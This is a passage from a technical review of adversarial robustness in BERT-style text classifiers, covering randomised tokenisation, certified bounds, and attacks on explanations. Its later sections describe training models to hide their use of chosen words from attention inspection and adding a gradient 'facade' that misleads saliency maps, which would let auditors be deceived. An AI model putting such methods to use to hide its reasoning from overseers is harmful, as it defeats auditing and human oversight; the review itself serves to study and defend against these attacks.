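A tokeniser normally splits a given word the same way every time, although its vocabulary often allows other splits. For example, "revolution" might be a single token, but it could also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on random splits so that the models would depend less on the usual one.

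Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1b, a left-to-right model, on questions about the letters in words. With standard training, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 6.1% when an attack searched for the most damaging way to split the same text into tokens. Training on tokenizations sampled uniformly over the whole input raised accuracy under attack to 69.6%. Accuracy on normally tokenized text stayed between 93.8% and 96.2%, depending on how many tokenizations the training used. Running the model takes no extra computation. This test is more demanding than InfoBERT's because the attack uses the target model's scores to guide its search, but they don't describe an attack designed specifically around the random training.

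We can infer little from this result about word substitution in BERT. An attacker who submits ordinary text to a classifier can't choose how the tokeniser cuts it, and replacing "dull" with "boring" changes the word rather than how it is cut. Random cuts might help against misspellings, which break a familiar word into unusual pieces, but Steger and colleagues didn't test this.

### Certified bounds

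All these experiments leave open whether a better attack would succeed. A certificate removes that doubt for a limited set of changes, by proving that none of them can flip the decision on a particular text. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) states the usual condition, which is that the embedding of each changed word stays within a distance ε of the original. The proof then has to show that

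```
margin(x') > 0   for every x' with  ‖x'_i − x_i‖ < ε  at the changed positions
                               and  x'_i = x_i       everywhere else
```

A certificate holds only up to a specific number of changed words. One that covers a change to any single word doesn't cover changes to two words at once, and TextFooler and BERT-Attack changed nine or ten words in an average IMDb review.

If an attacker can replace only one word, using a list of candidates, a defender can test every possible replacement. For a review of 200 words with 50 candidates for each, this takes 10,000 runs of the classifier. Testing every combination of two replacements takes about 50 million runs, and ten replacements take more than 10³³. Certification methods avoid this by calculating a range that must contain the margin for every permitted change. If the whole range is above zero, none of those changes can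 alter the decision.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives every number in the network a lowest and a highest possible value and carries these through the layers. The ranges get wider than they should because the method forgets that different numbers depend on the same input. Take a layer that turns two numbers into

```
y1 = (x1 + x2) / √2
y2 = (x1 − x2) / √2
```

Applying this layer twice gives back x1 and x2 exactly. If each can vary by ±0.01, then after twelve such layers each still varies by ±0.01. But interval bounds treat y1 and y2 as independent, so the calculated range grows by a factor of √2 in every layer and reaches ±0.64 after twelve. If x1 is the margin and equals 0.5, it stays between 0.49 and 0.51, but the calculated range runs from −0.14 to 1.14, so the bounds can't show that the margin stays positive. After 24 layers, the depth of BERT-large, the calculated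 range would be about ±41.

Attention makes this worse. Suppose two positions both have the value 1 and each attention weight can lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The weights add up to 1, so the output is always 1, but bounding each weight separately gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4. The attention scores are also products of queries and keys, and after the first layer both can depend on the changed word.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first verification algorithm for transformers and reported much tighter bounds than interval propagation gives. In sentiment analysis, their bounds also reflected how important different words were. Many tighter methods write each bound as a linear function of the input instead of a single number. In the example above, this would keep the range at 0.01, because every step is linear. Softmax, GELU, layer normalisation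 and the product of queries and keys are not linear, so each needs an allowance for error. Every layer adds these allowances to ranges that are already too wide. Researchers are still working on this problem, for example in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

The allowed region also depends on embedding distance rather than meaning, so it may leave out a good synonym or include a word that changes the correct label. For example, a certificate that covered both "ashamed" and its near neighbour "proud" would guarantee the same decision for opposite statements.

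Randomised smoothing avoids the calculation through the layers by classifying many copies of a text, each with random words swapped for synonyms, and taking a majority vote. A large enough majority gives a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the network gets deeper. Wang and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only substitutions from synonym lists drawn up in advance, which are hard to make complete. In 2020, they left certified methods out of their comparison because interval propagation didn't yet work for large language models and smoothing certified only limited robustness.

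A certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence, so it needs no separate test against such attackers. But it covers only certain kinds of changes to a text. A guarantee about replacing words, for example, doesn't apply to the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues, which add words in front of the text.

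## Can an attack mislead the explanation as well as the classifier?

Operators often show an explanation next to a classifier's decision so a person can catch mistakes. An attacker can undermine this check in three ways: change the label and keep the explanation, change the explanation and keep the label, or train the model to produce misleading explanations. All three are easier than they might seem because attacks and explanations often rely on the same calculation.

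### One calculation, two uses

A saliency map shades each word by the length of its input gradient g_j, or by the product g_j · x_j (gradient times input). HotFlip uses the same gradient to estimate what a replacement would do to the margin. With x_j' for the new word's embedding, the estimate has two parts:

```
fall in margin ≈ g_j · x_j − g_j · x_j'
```

The first part is the gradient-times-input score that an explanation would show for the old word, and the second is the corresponding score for the new word.

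Deletion scores overlap in the same way. TextFooler's importance score measures how much deleting a word lowers the correct label's score, and comprehensiveness measures the same drop for the predicted label. If the classifier was right and the explanation highlights one word, the two scores are equal unless deleting that word changes the predicted label.

In this example, a classifier labels the review "The plot is thin, but the cast is superb." positive with a margin of 1.8. The scores below are invented.

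| Word | Margin without the word | Attribution (fall in margin) | Most damaging permitted substitute | Margin after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | −0.6 | +2.4 | "excellent" | 1.5 |
| "but" | 1.1 | +0.7 | "yet" | 1.6 |
| "cast" | 1.5 | +0.3 | "ensemble" | 1.4 |
| "thin" | 3.0 | −1.2 | "flimsy" | −0.3 |

According to the attribution column, "superb" is the main reason for the positive label and "thin" counts against it. An attacker guided by these scores would try replacing "superb" first, but this achieves little because every close synonym is also a word of praise. Changing "thin" to "flimsy" flips the decision, although TextFooler would try "thin" last.

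A deletion score measures the effect of removing a word, while an attack swaps the word for the best replacement the rules allow, so the most influential word is not always the easiest to exploit. Attribution is still a useful first guess at which words to attack. Jin and colleagues found that attacks on random positions did much less damage.

### Changing the label and keeping the explanation

In *AdvChar*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) used explanations to guide an attack. Their method needs only the classifier's label and the explanation's word scores. It starts with the highest-scored word and swaps a character for a look-alike that is unfamiliar to the model. If the label doesn't change, it moves on to the next word. The method limits how much the words' order of importance can change, which keeps the new explanation close to the old one.

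They tested AdvChar on seven models, including BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with three explanation methods. The table gives averages over the models.

| Explanation method | SST-2: success | SST-2: queries | SST-2: characters changed | AG News: success | AG News: queries | AG News: characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 64.7% | 21 | 1.9 | 53.3% | 41 | 3.7 |
| Saliency map | 73.4% | 61 | 2.1 | 69.0% | 259 | 2.1 |
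| LIME | 69.6% | 18 | 1.7 | 74.6% | 34 | 1.8 |

For BERT alone, the average success rate over the three explanation methods was 75.0% on SST-2 and 67.3% on AG News.

To compare explanations before and after the attack, the team used intersection over union, the number of words highlighted in both explanations divided by the number highlighted in either. If each explanation highlights five words and four are the same, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. For BERT on SST-2, the score was 0.65 with SHAP and above 0.70 with LIME. On AG News, it was 0.59 with SHAP and 0.78 with saliency maps. TextBugger, which isn't designed to preserve the explanation, scored only 0.28 to 0.36 on SST-2.

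Part of that gap may come from the size of the edits. In one SST-2 setting, TextBugger changed an average of 8.5 characters per text, compared with 1.6 for AdvChar. Abdukhamidov and colleagues don't report results for AdvChar without its limit on the order of importance, so it is unclear how much that limit contributes.

An explanation that stays similar after an attack can still be correct. Suppose an odd character in "superb" makes BERT split the word into meaningless pieces and label the review negative. The text at that position decided the label both before and after the edit, so an explanation that highlights it both times could be faithful.

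It is also unclear whether these explanations would deceive anyone. A moderator sees only the altered text, so a deceptive explanation would have to make the wrong label look right. Highlighting "superb" as the reason for a negative label should make a reader suspicious. Two human evaluators found the explanations from before and after the attack very similar, but the study didn't measure whether the explanations led people to accept the wrong label.

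Simple defences worked fairly well against AdvChar. On SST-2, training BERT briefly on texts with random symbols lowered the attack's success rate to 24%, and converting look-alike characters back to ordinary ones before classification lowered it to 14%. The conversion would do nothing against an attack that replaces whole words with other correctly spelled words.

### Changing the explanation and keeping the label

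*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) presents TextExplanationFooler, an attack that searches for edits that change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted label the same. It follows the same two steps as TextFooler. First it masks each word and measures how much the explanation changes, whereas TextFooler measures how much the label's score drops. Then it goes through the words in order of importance, tries up to 15 synonyms for each, and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the label.

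They ran the attack on five datasets, with BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and three older networks. For saliency maps, integrated gradients and attention weights, it substantially lowered the correlation between the scores before and after the attack. In one film review, it replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The classifier's confidence stayed the same, but the correlation between the integrated-gradients scores before and after was 0.18.

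No model was clearly more resistant than the others for saliency maps or integrated gradients. Attention weights in transformers were somewhat more stable, but BERT's later layers were less stable than its earlier ones. This is a further problem for methods such as CLS-A, which use only the last layer.

The choice of word position seems to matter less in attacks on the explanation than in attacks on the label. In tests on two recurrent networks, choosing positions at random and then picking the most damaging synonym worked almost as well as the full attack. Choosing good positions and then a random synonym worked little better than a fully random attack. If the same is true of BERT, protecting a few important words would do little to stabilise an explanation.

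Some of the edits also change the meaning. In a news item about Romania, the attack replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton". The topic is still world news, but it is reasonable for an explanation to change when the text is about a different person.

The team's follow-up therefore takes the size of the edit into account. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, define the fragility of an explanation as

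```
k = max over edited texts x' with the same label of

      distance between the explanations of x and x'
      ---------------------------------------------
              distance between x and x'
```

The distance between explanations is (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two sets of word scores. The distance between texts can be (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings. A high k means a small edit changed the explanation a lot.

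Their new attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, takes substitute words from a masked language model instead of a synonym list, so they fit the context better. In one example, it changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key". The sentence similarity was 0.98 and the correlation between explanations was −0.05, so the formula gives a k of about 50. The paper reports 30, which would make sense if its examples leave out the halving in the text distance. Across most models and datasets, the new attack raised the estimate of fragility by 30 to 50% when sentence embeddings were used to measure the distance between texts.

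A correlation over a sentence this short depends on only a few numbers, one of which belongs to the replaced word. Also, although the label stayed the same, the probability of "negative" fell from 0.99 to 0.95, which for two classes means that the margin fell from 4.6 to 2.9. The classifier was therefore responding differently to the two sentences, so some change in the explanation was justified.

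*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results for integrated gradients and LIME. In an SST-2 example with DistilBERT, the integrated-gradients explanation differed more from the original with each replacement, while the prediction stayed correct. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so this fragility is not limited to methods that use the model's internals.

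### Training a model to give misleading explanations

The person with a motive to deceive may also be the developer, for instance a company that has to convince an auditor that its hiring software ignores gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide their use of chosen words from anyone who inspects attention. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

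```
penalty = −λ · log(1 − total attention on the chosen words)
```

The penalty is zero when the chosen words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 1. In BERT, it applied to attention from [CLS], and one version penalised the head that gave the chosen words the most attention. The table shows results for that version with λ = 1. The attention columns give the largest share that any head gave to the chosen words, averaged over texts.

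| Task | Chosen words | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary BERT: accuracy | Ordinary BERT: attention | Trained to hide: accuracy | Trained to hide: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | under 0.001% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Gender words | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | under 0.0001% |
| Sentiment, with an unrelated sentence added | The whole review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.2% | under 0.001% |
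| Admission from reference letters | Rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7% | 28.9% | 75.9% | under 0.01% |

On the sentiment task, the classifier gives almost no attention to the review but still gets 90% of the answers right, which it could not do without using the review.

The deception also worked on people, though the study was small and used a recurrent network instead of BERT. Three graduate students saw 50 biographies with words highlighted by the ordinary attention weights and judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they judged that it had influenced 0%, although that model also relied on gender. They rated how well the highlighted words captured the model's reasons, giving the manipulated weights 2.67 out of 4 and the ordinary weights 3.00.

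Attention is not the only kind of explanation that a developer can manipulate. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did the same with gradients. They trained a small second network, the facade, to give every class nearly the same score while having large gradients at words of their choice. Then they added its outputs to those of a fine-tuned BERT:

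```
merged output   = BERT output   + facade output
merged gradient = BERT gradient + facade gradient
```

The facade adds almost nothing to the output but dominates the gradient. This is possible because a function's value can stay nearly constant while its slope is large. For example, 0.01 · sin(1000u) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. This is even easier to achieve with the facade, because its output has to be nearly constant only at the embeddings of real words, not at the points between them.

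The facade's vectors have 256 numbers and BERT's have 768. The merged model's vectors therefore have 1,024, the same as BERT-large's, so it runs on standard BERT-large code. The next table shows how often the first word of an SST-2 sentence got the highest score. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input.

| Model | Accuracy | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
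|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 92.7% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Merged with the facade | 92.8% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 2.8% |
| Same, with BERT also trained to have small gradients | 92.4% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 47.8% |

The original and merged models gave the same label for 99% of the sentences. In a task to tell physicians from surgeons, a facade that highlighted common words such as "the" lowered the gradient score of gender pronouns from 15% above the average word's score to 56% below it.

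A likely reason that integrated gradients resist the attack is that they average the slope along a path, where the facade's steep rises and falls largely cancel. The remainder is small, but it matters once BERT's own gradients have been reduced, as in the last row. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the resistance to implementation invariance, which means that two models with equal outputs on every input get equal scores. But plain gradients have this property too, since identical functions have identical slopes.

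The facade also misleads HotFlip, which shares this calculation. On the original BERT, HotFlip flipped 31.7% of SST-2 decisions with one replacement. On the merged model, it needed two replacements to flip about the same share (31.4%), because it usually wasted one on the input's first word. This doesn't make the classifier safer, since TextFooler uses only the model's outputs and would still find the words that matter.

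### Why the same decision allows different explanations

Training scores a classifier on its output, which depends on the final [CLS] vector. Many internal computations can produce the same vector, or at least the same margin, but an explanation method can give quite different explanations for them. There are several ways to change the explanation without changing the decision.

One way a model can make up for low attention to a word is to lengthen the word's vector, since the word's contribution to a head's output depends on the product of the two. In their simplest model, which applies attention directly to word embeddings, Pruthi and colleagues saw the embeddings of the chosen words grow longer as attention on them fell during training.

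A classifier can also use information from words that receive no attention. In a recurrent network trained to hide its use of pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on those words to zero. Accuracy stayed above 99% because the network had already copied the information to neighbouring positions.

For BERT, they tried to block this route by preventing the chosen words and the other words from attending to each other, but [CLS] could still attend to both. It is not clear how BERT kept its accuracy. If the penalty covered only the last layer, [CLS] could have picked up the information in an earlier layer and kept it through the residual connection. The block may also have let information through. It multiplies the blocked attention weights by zero, and if this happens after the softmax, the remaining weights add up to less than 1 by an amount that depends on the blocked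 words.

The facade changes how the output would respond to small changes in the embeddings, which no real text can produce. It leaves the attention weights and routes in the original BERT unchanged.

Explanations based on deletion are harder to manipulate in these ways. If two models give the same outputs for the full text and for every shortened version, their deletion scores are identical, even if the models differ internally. To change the scores, a developer has to change the outputs on shortened texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* found that a model that detects such texts can do this. Wang and colleagues recommend using several explanation methods that differ as much as possible.

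### Is the method unstable, or the model?

A faithful explanation can change even when the label doesn't, because a classifier can reach the same label for different reasons. If a review praises both the acting and the script, an edit to one of them may make the classifier rely on the other, and a faithful explanation should then change. Ivankay and colleagues, however, call explanations unfaithful when they change but the label doesn't, because they assume that similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations.

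The fragility score k can't answer this, because it depends on both the method and the model. The two papers by Ivankay and colleagues measure how similar the two explanations are to each other and how similar the two texts are, but not whether either explanation was faithful.

A deletion test on both texts would help. Replacing words one for one keeps the positions aligned, so r can stand for the positions highlighted in the original text x, and r' for those highlighted in the edited text x'. Let D(x, r) be the fall in the margin when those positions are deleted from x. Then compute

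```
original text:  D(x, r)   − D(x, r')
edited text:    D(x', r') − D(x', r)
```

If both differences are positive, each explanation fits its own text better than the other explanation does, and the model really has changed what it relies on. If either difference is negative, the method has highlighted the wrong words in at least one of the texts.

Suppose that the original is "The cast is superb and the script is witty." and the edit changes "superb" to "fine". The explanation moves from "superb" to "witty". In the original, deleting "superb" lowers the margin by 2.0 and deleting "witty" lowers it by 0.8. There are two possible results for the edited text:

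| In the edited text | Fall without "fine" | Fall without "witty" | Difference | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | +1.6 | The model |
| Result 2 | 1.9 | 0.3 | −1.6 | The method |

One pair of texts proves little, because this test shares the weaknesses of other deletion tests. It would need many pairs, random deletions for comparison, and edits that preserve the label and keep the margin nearly constant.

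The facade misleads the explanation, although the merged model makes nearly the same decisions as the original. The merged model's gradient scores point to the first word, but HotFlip wastes replacements on this word, which confirms that it rarely matters. The gradient still describes the merged model's slope correctly, but that slope does not measure how much the word matters.

The same can happen without any manipulation. For a small edit, the gradient changes by roughly the curvature of the margin times the change in the embedding. Where the margin is strongly curved, the gradient can change direction sharply while the margin hardly changes. This instability is a real property of the model, even if it reveals little about which words are necessary for the decision.

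If so, training differently should make explanations more stable, and recent evidence suggests that it can. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can make attributions more robust with almost no overhead, an effect they link to curvature. They also prove that the gains often don't carry over to explanations based on softmax attention, because softmax constrains how the weights can spread. Replacing softmax with another form of attention restored the gains in their transformers. The result concerns deep networks in general, not [CLS] classifiers in particular, but it suggests that better training alone may not stabilise the attention maps of a standard BERT.
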